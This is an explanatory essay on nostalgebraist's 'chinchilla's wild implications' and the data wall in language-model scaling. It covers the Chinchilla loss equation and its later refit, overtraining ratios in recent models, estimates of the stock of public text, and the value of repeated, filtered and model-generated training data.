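# nostalgebraist's "chinchilla's wild implications" and the data wall in language-model scaling

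## What did the post argue, and from what scaling law?

"chinchilla's wild implications" is a blog post that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published in July 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that the AI laboratory DeepMind had announced that March. With it, DeepMind published a scaling law, a fitted equation that predicts how good a language model will be from the resources used to train it. nostalgebraist argued from this law that training text, more than model size, had come to limit how much language models could improve.

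Second-hand accounts of the post agree on that outline. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, summarise the post as claiming that high-quality training data would soon become a bottleneck. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, call the post popular and report that it used the law's fitted constants to illustrate the idea that developers might be "running out of data". Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, takes from the post an estimate of about 3.2 trillion tokens for all publicly available text.

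### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and learns to predict the next one. Its size, N, is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a large body of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. D is the number of tokens the model processes during pretraining.

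Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023), an explainer on the scaling law, describes perplexity, a closely related quantity, as roughly the number of options the model is choosing among at each step. A loss of 2.0, in natural logarithms, corresponds to about 7.4 options, and a loss of 1.69 to about 5.4.

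Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Researchers still estimate it with a rule from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and the training algorithm does about four more to work out the corrections. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the number of parameters can train on only half as many tokens.

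### Two answers to one question

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concluded that a developer with more compute should use nearly all of the increase to make the model larger, rather than to train it on more tokens. In their experiments, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, while the data needed grew only as compute to the power 0.27. Ten times the compute meant a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on about 1.8 times as many tokens. A thousand times the compute meant a model some 155 times larger, trained on only 6.5 times the data.

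Developers built larger models but trained them on roughly the same amount of data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind re-examined how to split compute between model size and training data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time each and noted which run had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and plotted loss against size. Each plot had a clear minimum,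 because models that were too small lacked capacity and models that were too large saw too few tokens. Third, they fitted a single equation to all the final losses. The three methods gave optimal model size as growing with compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. This implies that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, each by roughly 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold.

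Hoffmann and colleagues give a mostly technical explanation for the disagreement. Training makes large corrections to the parameters early and small ones near the end, on a schedule that developers fix in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and treated the loss partway through a long run as the loss of a short one. The corrections are still large at that point, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop there. This made training on less data look less effective than it was and distorted the estimated trade-off. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best-split line bends somewhat as models grow.

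They estimated that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. To test this at full scale, they took the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. (The budgets match only approximately, since 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.) Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but did better on almost every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and was worse in only four subjects. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of tasks, it scored 65.1% against 54.4%.

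Some of that gain may have other causes. Chinchilla used an improved training algorithm and split text into tokens slightly differently, and its training data, over four times as large, was more likely to include test material. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge this leakage problem for tests of text prediction and put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought it was less of a concern. They also had only two comparable runs at this scale. Still, they predicted the direction of the result before training Chinchilla, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

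Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed compute budget between model size and data to get the lowest loss. Gopher's ratio was about one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the scaling law as the 20-to-1 ratio.

### The loss equation

The post drew on the third of DeepMind's methods, the equation for loss:

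L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable. As Nardo points out, people write both "tomorrow is Monday" and "tomorrow is Tuesday". The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues later refitted the constants and got different values, but these are the numbers nostalgebraist had.

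Putting the large models of the time into the equation gives the following.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

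Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and its predicted loss is about 0.012 lower. The predicted loss fell by 0.057 from Gopher to Chinchilla, even though Chinchilla has only a quarter as many parameters, because the data term fell much more than the size term rose. The data term made up more than four fifths of the loss that Gopher could in principle have avoided.

The equation can also be used to check whether a model's compute is well split between parameters and tokens. At the best split, shifting a little compute from tokens to parameters doesn't change the loss, which requires α times the size term to equal β times the data term. With the printed exponents, the size term should then be about 0.82 times the data term. The ratio is 0.21 for Gopher and 0.51 for Chinchilla, so by this equation even Chinchilla is too large for its budget. This is why the third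 method recommended 40 billion parameters, while the other two recommended nearly 70 billion.

If D is fixed, increasing N shrinks the size term towards zero but leaves the data term unchanged, so the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β. With 300 billion tokens, that floor is about 1.941, while Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.937. Taken literally, the formula implies that no model trained on Gopher's quantity of text could match Chinchilla, however large it was. But a small change in the constants would reverse the 0.004 difference, so the safer conclusion is that an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would do about as well as a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion.

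Kaplan and colleagues had already reported that returns diminish when either parameters or data stay fixed while the other grows, and their equation has the same kind of floor. DeepMind's constants changed the estimate of how close the largest models already were to that floor. Multiplying Gopher's parameters by ten would lower its predicted loss from 1.993 to 1.965, while multiplying its tokens by ten would lower it to 1.874.

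### From the equation to the thesis

Hoffmann and colleagues had already reached part of this conclusion, writing that larger, high-quality datasets would "play a key role in any further scaling" and calling for more attention to collecting them. According to those who cite it, the post went further by using the fitted equation to show how much of the remaining loss was due to data, and by comparing the demand for text with an estimate of the supply.

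The data needed to train a compute-optimal model grows quickly with the model's size. DeepMind projected 3.7 trillion tokens for a model of GPT-3's size, 5.9 trillion for one of Gopher's size, and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion parameters. If the public supply was 3.2 trillion, as nostalgebraist estimated, it was too small for even a compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size. Halving the data term takes about twelve times as many tokens, whereas halving the size term takes about eight times as many parameters. Developers can buy more chips and build larger models, but they cannot get twelve times as much public text. On this reasoning, data is the binding constraint, meaning that it stops progress before the other inputs do.

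The thesis runs together three claims that do not stand or fall as one.

- The large models of 2020 to 2022 had trained on too little data for their size. Chinchilla's results support this directly, and it would survive considerable errors in the equation.
- More parameters could not make up for the missing data. This rests on the equation, and in particular on the size of the data term. It is also a matter of degree. On Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens the floor is 1.853, so a larger model could still remove up to 0.083 of its loss. Only near the floor do extra parameters become almost worthless.
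- The supply of text may run out. No scaling law can establish this. It depends on how much usable text exists, and on whether a model can learn from the same text more than once or from text that other models have written.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to runs of less than one epoch (one full pass through the dataset), so it describes training in which every token is fresh. Their evidence doesn't cover repeated data. Chinchilla itself was trained with some repetition, covering the largest web portion of the dataset 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times.

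A model with a lower loss does not always perform better in practice. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* cites a case from Google's report on its PaLM 2 models, in which a model of 9.5 billion parameters reached a lower loss than one of 16.1 billion on the same compute, but the larger model did better on practical tasks. A limit on how low the loss can go is therefore not quite a limit on ability, although the Chinchilla comparison suggests that ability usually improves as loss falls.

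### Early reactions

The DeepMind result was quickly accepted. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave its 2022 Outstanding Paper award to the conference version, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues. The result's implications for the pace of AI were more open to dispute.

Nardo's essay appeared in September 2022, two months after the post, and came out of a paid work trial at the research group Epoch AI. Nardo looked at 45 language models from 2018 to 2022 and found that training data had grown faster than Kaplan's law recommended but more slowly than DeepMind's. Nardo expected developers to switch to DeepMind's law and calculated that, if 3.2 trillion tokens was a hard cap, they would then reach it in December 2023 instead of May 2025. After that, all further growth in compute would have to go into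 parameters.

Nardo listed eight implications for forecasts and was most confident in this one, that data would run out earlier. The next was that AI would master tasks with plentiful data sooner than tasks with little. This worried Nardo because far more has been written about making AI more capable than about making it safe. Nardo also expected companies with large private stores of text, such as Facebook and Google, to gain an advantage over laboratories without them once public text ran out.

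The essay gave reasons why advanced AI might now arrive sooner and reasons why it might arrive later. Developers could improve their models immediately by rebalancing them, which suggested an earlier arrival. But some forecasts were based on when models would have as many parameters as the human brain has synapses, and slower growth in model size pushed those dates back. Nardo's most tentative argument was that people learn language from far less text than models do, so there must be room for algorithms that use data better, and progress might be faster than the old law implied.

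In the comments, Felix Hofstätter objected to that argument, saying that dependence on new ideas could just as well slow things down, because nobody can schedule an insight the way a company schedules chip purchases. Nardo compared the situation to a runner who posts a good halfway time with her shoelaces untied, and argued that learning of the handicap should make one expect a faster finish. Paradiddle replied that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, while research programmes can stagnate for years. Paradiddle's reply seems right to me about timing, since the brain's example shows that better use of data is possible, but not when anyone will find out how.

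Another commenter, jacob_cannell, thought the data limit showed that the current recipe was "vastly too data-inefficient" to reach human-level general intelligence, since the brain learns from orders of magnitude less data. The commenter ESRogs expected developers to get around the limit by having models generate new training text, with an evaluation step before any of it is used for training.

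## Does the argument survive corrections to the scaling law?

The quantitative part of the post's argument depends on five fitted constants, and at least two of them were wrong. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce the loss equation from DeepMind's training runs and got different values for E, the loss no model can avoid, and β, the exponent that determines how quickly loss falls as training text increases.

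### Rebuilding the data from a figure

They worked from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper. Each dot is one training run, with its position giving the model's size and compute and its colour giving the final loss. They converted the plot to a vector image, read the coordinates and colour of every dot, and translated the colours back into losses. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so each loss is accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of DeepMind's more than 400 runs, set aside five with unusually high losses, and fitted the equation to the other 240.

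They found two faults in the original fit. The first was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. Because β is an exponent on a very large number, the rounded value inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The second fault was that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the constants until the equation's errors stop shrinking, stopped before it reached the best fit. DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to trigger an early stop. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper gave a strangely narrow range for the exponent for optimal model size, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

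With both faults removed, the equation becomes:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Rounding caused most of the poor fit, but restoring the missing digits does not fully correct it. The original constants for DeepMind's third method implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, which is consistent with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

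### Gopher and Chinchilla recalculated

The table gives results for the constants nostalgebraist used, the same constants before rounding, and the refit. The last column shows the lowest loss a model of any size could reach on Gopher's 300 billion tokens.

| Constants | Gopher: size term | Gopher: data term | Chinchilla: size term | Chinchilla: data term | Chinchilla's loss | Floor at 300 billion tokens |
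|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 1.941 |
| Unrounded | 0.053 | 0.221 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 | 1.914 |
| Refit | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 1.949 |

Gopher is short of data in every row. Under the refit, the size term is about 1.05 times the data term when a compute budget is split well. Gopher's ratio is 0.38. Chinchilla's is 1.08, which is close to ideal, whereas the printed constants made even Chinchilla look too large for its budget. Gopher's imbalance is still smaller than the post's figures implied, because the data term makes up 72% of its avoidable loss, down from 83%. Ten times as many tokens would lower Gopher's loss by 0.075, and ten times as many parameters would lower it by 0.028. Adding data therefore still helps more than adding parameters, but by a factor of less than three, compared with more than four under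 the printed constants.

The more dramatic claim, that no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, does not survive the corrections. E is the same for both models, and an infinitely large model has no size term. Such a model trained on 300 billion tokens therefore beats Chinchilla if Chinchilla's size term is larger than the reduction in the data term that Chinchilla gets from its extra text. With the printed constants, the size term is 0.083 and the reduction is 0.088, so Chinchilla wins narrowly. With the unrounded constants, the figures are 0.085 and 0.078, so the infinitely large model wins, and restoring two missing digits in one exponent is enough to reverse the result. With the refit, the figures are 0.081 and 0.057, so the infinitely large model wins by more.

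How large the rival model must be depends heavily on the constants. With the unrounded original constants, it needs more than 100 trillion parameters, which is still impossible in practice. With the refit constants, it needs about 2.2 trillion, or 31 times Chinchilla's size, and nearly seven times its training compute. So extra parameters can make up for missing text, but they take so much compute that no developer with access to more text would choose them.

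The refit also removes an asymmetry in the exponents that supported the post's argument. Halving the data term now takes 6.7 times as many tokens, down from about twelve, and halving the size term takes 7.3 times as many parameters, down from about eight. The loss equation no longer makes text harder to scale than parameters, so the case for a data limit has to rest on how much text exists. The refit doesn't change DeepMind's projections of data demand, because they already assumed about 21 tokens per parameter.

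### How far to trust the refit

The new constants are imprecise. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the equation to 4,000 random resamples of their data and got standard errors of 0.03 for E, about 0.02 for each exponent, 125 for A and 1,293 for B, which is more than half of B itself. The errors are correlated because a higher B can offset a higher β, so the error on the predicted loss can't be calculated from these standard errors alone.

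The crossover is sensitive to whether the five discarded runs are included. When Besiroglu and colleagues put them back, β rose to 0.452 and E to 1.89. With those constants, a model of about half a trillion parameters would match Chinchilla on 300 billion tokens, using only about one and a half times Chinchilla's compute. Yet the runs themselves suggest that large models do poorly with so little data. The five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some runs in their group had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. Nobody has explained why. A model with 2.2 trillion parameters and 300 billion tokens would have a ratio of 0.14, well within the range where real models did much worse than the equation predicts. The refit's answer to the post may therefore overestimate how well large models would perform.

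Extrapolating beyond the recovered runs adds to the doubt. They stop at 16.2 billion parameters, 318 billion tokens and 1.3 × 10²² operations. Chinchilla used about 45 times as much compute as the largest run, and the hypothetical rival has over 130 times as many parameters as the largest model in those runs.

The shape of the equation may be wrong as well. It adds a size term to a data term, which means that the benefit of extra parameters never depends on how much text the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two large grids of training runs. They found that the additive equation works well in the middle of the grid and errs most at the corners, where size and data are most out of proportion. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

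L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, the new equation is the same as DeepMind's. On the two grids, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. A value below 1 means that parameters and data reinforce each other, so making a model larger helps less when text is scarce. This supports the post's general claim but not its calculations. On the original Chinchilla runs, however, k was about 0.77, and the new equation predicted about as well as DeepMind's. Videau and colleagues suggest that the strength of the interaction varies between datasets partly because training settings differ.

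### Is 20 tokens per parameter still the right ratio?

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper do not match its descriptions of the models. A standard formula applied to those descriptions disagrees with the reported count for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A modified formula reproduces 44 of the 50 reported counts. Refitting the law with the reported counts or with either formula's counts barely changed the constants, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

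They then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways, and refitted the law each time.

- Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the level of the best ratio but left it constant as compute grew.
- Adding a fixed number to every count, or subtracting one, made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. With the largest changes, about 40 million parameters against a smallest model of 42 million, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.
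- Stretching or compressing the range of sizes also tilted the trend.
- Random noise mostly widened the uncertainty, although heavy noise raised the ratio too.

Kaplan and colleagues introduced something like the second distortion when they left the parameters that represent the vocabulary out of their counts. Those parameters make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song (2024), whose work Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, traced much of the disagreement between Kaplan's law and DeepMind's to that choice.

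Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla. Their tests support this for errors in parameter counts. But they used the same additive equation throughout, so they cannot rule out the problem that Videau and colleagues describe. A stable ratio is also weak evidence about the loss of an enormous model on a small dataset.

The ratio is also less certain at larger scales. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit allows anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ operations. On one of Videau and colleagues' grids, the best ratio fell as compute grew, but on the other, their equation implied it would rise.

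Mistakes in the ratio waste surprisingly little compute, though. Meta planned its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DeepMind's second method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. The true curve is not quite a parabola, and the error grows when the sampled model sizes are not centred on the best one. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, refitted Meta's published runs and found that the method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. They estimated that this wasted 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million.

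### Why developers train far past the optimum

The compute-optimal ratio doesn't account for the cost of running a model after training. A model half the size costs about half as much to run for as long as anyone uses it. Developers therefore overtrain, which means they train a smaller model on more text than would be compute-optimal.

Under the refit, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.6 trillion tokens to reach the same loss. That is 2.6 times as much text but only 30% more training compute, and the smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in use. Halving the size again, to 17.5 billion parameters, would require about 29 trillion tokens, 21 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on, and five times its training compute.

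Developers kept close to the 20-to-1 rule at first. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists Meta's LLaMA-65B at 22 tokens per parameter in February 2023 and Falcon-180B at 19 that September. But in July 2023 Meta had already trained both the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which put the smaller one at 286. By September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, had reached 554. The largest model in a family usually stays much nearer the optimum, as Czech and colleagues also observe.

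Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which need two ratios, one for active parameters and one for total parameters. The active parameters are the ones each token passes through. Their number largely determines the compute needed to process a token, while the total reflects how much the model can store. The 2026 figures below come from the developers' reports, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The earlier figures come from Epoch AI's table.

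| Model | Year of source | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 18 trillion | 248 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 16 |
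| MiniMax-M2 | 2026 | 29.2 trillion | 2,980 | 127 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 45 trillion | 2,810 | 82 |

(DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tokens include images as well as text. Its ratios use the 16 billion parameters active when it writes and the 552 billion in its main network, leaving out a separate memory module of 196 billion.)

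Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that training tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025 among models whose parameters anyone can download. By then, recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The comparison is inexact for mixture-of-experts models, because DeepMind fitted its law to models that use every parameter for every token. If all parameters are counted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost exactly 20 tokens per parameter, which is the Chinchilla ratio. But training sets grew about 32-fold from Chinchilla to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so demand for data has risen whichever ratio is used.

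This demand differs from the kind the post described. By the refitted equation, Llama 3-70B has a size term of 0.081 and a data term of only 0.032, so doubling its parameters would lower its loss more than twice as much as doubling its text. Those constants come from DeepMind's data and are only a rough guide to Meta's model, but overtraining should produce a difference in this direction. Gopher had too little text for its size, whereas an overtrained model has too few parameters for its text. Its developer chose a smaller model and more text to reduce running costs. If text became scarce, the developer could train a larger model on the same text and accept higher running costs, but enlarging Gopher in the same way would have done little to lower its loss.

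## How much text is there, and how far can it be stretched?

nostalgebraist put the supply of public text at about 3.2 trillion tokens, and developers have since trained on many times that. Researchers at Epoch AI later made a much larger and more detailed estimate. In a 2024 revision of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that language models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

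### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index contains 250 billion pages (95% interval: 100 billion to 1,200 billion). An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures give a total of about 440 trillion tokens. When they simulated the uncertainty in each figure, the median was 510 trillion tokens (95% interval: 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion).

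They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is too poor in quality to be worth training on, and earlier filtering experiments suggested that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it. That leaves roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. They multiplied this by up to five, because a model can benefit from training on the same text more than once. The 300 trillion figure is therefore the amount of fresh text that the stock is worth when repeated, and the stock itself is perhaps a third of that size.

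Training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections of demand, one that continued this trend and one based on expected growth in compute. In their median estimate, demand reaches the stock of text in 2028. If developers overtrain models, using five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, they reach the limit about a year earlier.

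The 2022 version of the paper forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues later moved the date back four years for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to work better than books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger, and experiments on repeating text raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. A forecast that changes this much in two years deserves some caution, but even a large error in the stock has a modest effect on the date. If the use of text grows 2.4-fold a year, ten times as much text lasts only 2.6 years longer.

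The 2024 figures appear to be Epoch AI's latest. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, still cited Epoch as expecting the text to run out "within six years", which matches the late end of the 2024 range. Stan also points out that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content and English for nearly half, and that large Chinese platforms such as WeChat do not share their text with outside developers.

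### What the stock would buy

The refitted loss equation gives a rough idea of what a developer could do with this much text at 20 tokens per parameter. The rows below cover the middle and both ends of the 90% interval.

| Stock (tokens) | Parameters | Training operations | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 0.018 | 0.016 | 1.851 |
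| 300 trillion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 0.013 | 0.011 | 1.840 |
| 1,000 trillion | 50 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.008 | 0.007 | 1.832 |

Training the model in the middle row would take about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute, and about 540 times the 5 × 10²⁵ operations that Villalobos and colleagues cite for GPT-4. Their figure for the compute at exhaustion, 5 × 10²⁸, is higher than the middle row's because they expect the stock to have grown to about 400 trillion tokens by then. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974, so this model would remove about 85% of Chinchilla's avoidable loss. But the equation is being used far beyond the data it was fitted to, and the standard error on E alone, 0.03, is larger than the model's remaining avoidable loss.

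A developer who had used all the text could still enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would be equivalent to up to about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before progress levelled off. The refitted constants give a similar figure, a factor of about 80. The post was right that the curve flattens when text is fixed, but with this much text it flattens only at a scale far beyond that of the 2022 models.

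Other sources of human text would add less than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Using all of this text would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, and would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

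### Reading the same text again

The factor of up to five for repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), who trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters and were trained on subsets of a web corpus for up to 1,500 epochs. Some experiments fixed the amount of distinct text and varied the model's size and the number of epochs. Others fixed the compute and trained each successive model on less distinct text for more epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for a single epoch.

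To extend DeepMind's equation, they replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant, 15.4. The formula is based on the assumption that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, about 6% for this value of R*, so their total value approaches a limit.

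- Four epochs means three repeats, and D′ = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))) = 3.73U. Four readings are worth 3.73 times as much fresh text as one reading.
- Sixteen epochs means fifteen repeats, and D′ = 10.6U. About a third of the reading has been wasted.
- With unlimited epochs, D′ never exceeds 16.4U.

Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that parameters beyond the best number for the amount of distinct text lose value in the same way as repeated tokens, and found that the extra parameters lose it faster. This supports the post's claim that model size is a poor substitute for text. They also replaced up to half of the text with computer code without hurting performance on language tasks. They estimate that doubling the data with code and then training on all of it four times would work about as well as having eight times the original text.

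Their formula is weak at high repetition because it implies that more epochs never do harm. Some of their models did get worse partway through training, but they excluded such outliers from the fit. Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the effect more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They trained models from 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, with training budgets of 5 to 300 tokens per parameter. For each model size, they also trained models for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text. This let them find how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run, without relying on a fitted law.

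Chai and Xiong found that a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, but later ones lost value quickly. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about four or five epochs in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula puts that point at about 25 epochs. The two studies conflict less at four epochs than this suggests, because loss falls so slowly with more data that it barely rises even when repeated tokens are worth considerably less than fresh ones. At 20 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's equation predicts that training for four epochs raises loss by only about 0.01 bits per byte of text compared with using only fresh data.

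If a repeated token is worth half as much as a fresh one, training for five epochs is equivalent to having three times as much distinct text, and training for ten epochs is equivalent to having 5.5 times as much. The multiplier in Epoch AI's estimate therefore looks about right, but stretching the stock of text sixteenfold does not look feasible.

Chai and Xiong also found that the harm from repetition depends on the number of extra epochs divided by the distinct tokens per parameter, so the best number of epochs on a fixed set of text is lower for a larger model. With one billion distinct tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to the model's size, the best number stayed near four on web pages. In their fitted results for a fixed set of text, adding either parameters or epochs beyond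 a certain point raises the loss, whereas in DeepMind's equation the loss only levels off. But their models were small, and they trained without weight decay, a standard technique that makes repetition less harmful. Larger models with better settings might do well with more epochs.

### Choosing better text

Developers can also get more from the web by choosing which text to keep. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better models. They took a published model recipe and a public training corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the largest budget they tried, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0. The newer model recipes cut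 it by a factor of 3.7.

The 2019 corpus, made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, held only about 9 billion tokens. But a compute-optimal run of 10¹⁹ operations needs fewer than 6 billion, so the gain probably came from better text rather than more of it. The gain was larger than Villalobos and colleagues had expected. They had called the gains from selecting data modest, citing an experiment in which pruning a dataset helped less than tripling its size.

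Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, whereas a large one may be able to absorb almost any text and pick out what is useful. Strict filtering also shrinks the corpus, so a developer who keeps only the best pages has to repeat them dozens of times. They add that their measure undervalues work on models, much of which went into making very large training runs possible. The objection about repetition seems the most serious for the data wall, given Chai and Xiong's results. Selection saves compute while text is plentiful, but once text is scarce, a developer has to repeat other pages to replace the ones it rejects.

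### Training on text from other models

Models can write almost unlimited amounts of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The best-known objection to using such text comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which describes how a series of models degrades when each one is trained on the output of the last. Any finite sample will miss some rare events, so the next model is not trained on them and cannot produce them. Over many generations, the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

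They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they first trained further on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset of the same size, they used it to train the next generation, and so on. With no original text after the first round, performance worsened, and later generations made errors that the first model would never have made. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance degraded only slightly.

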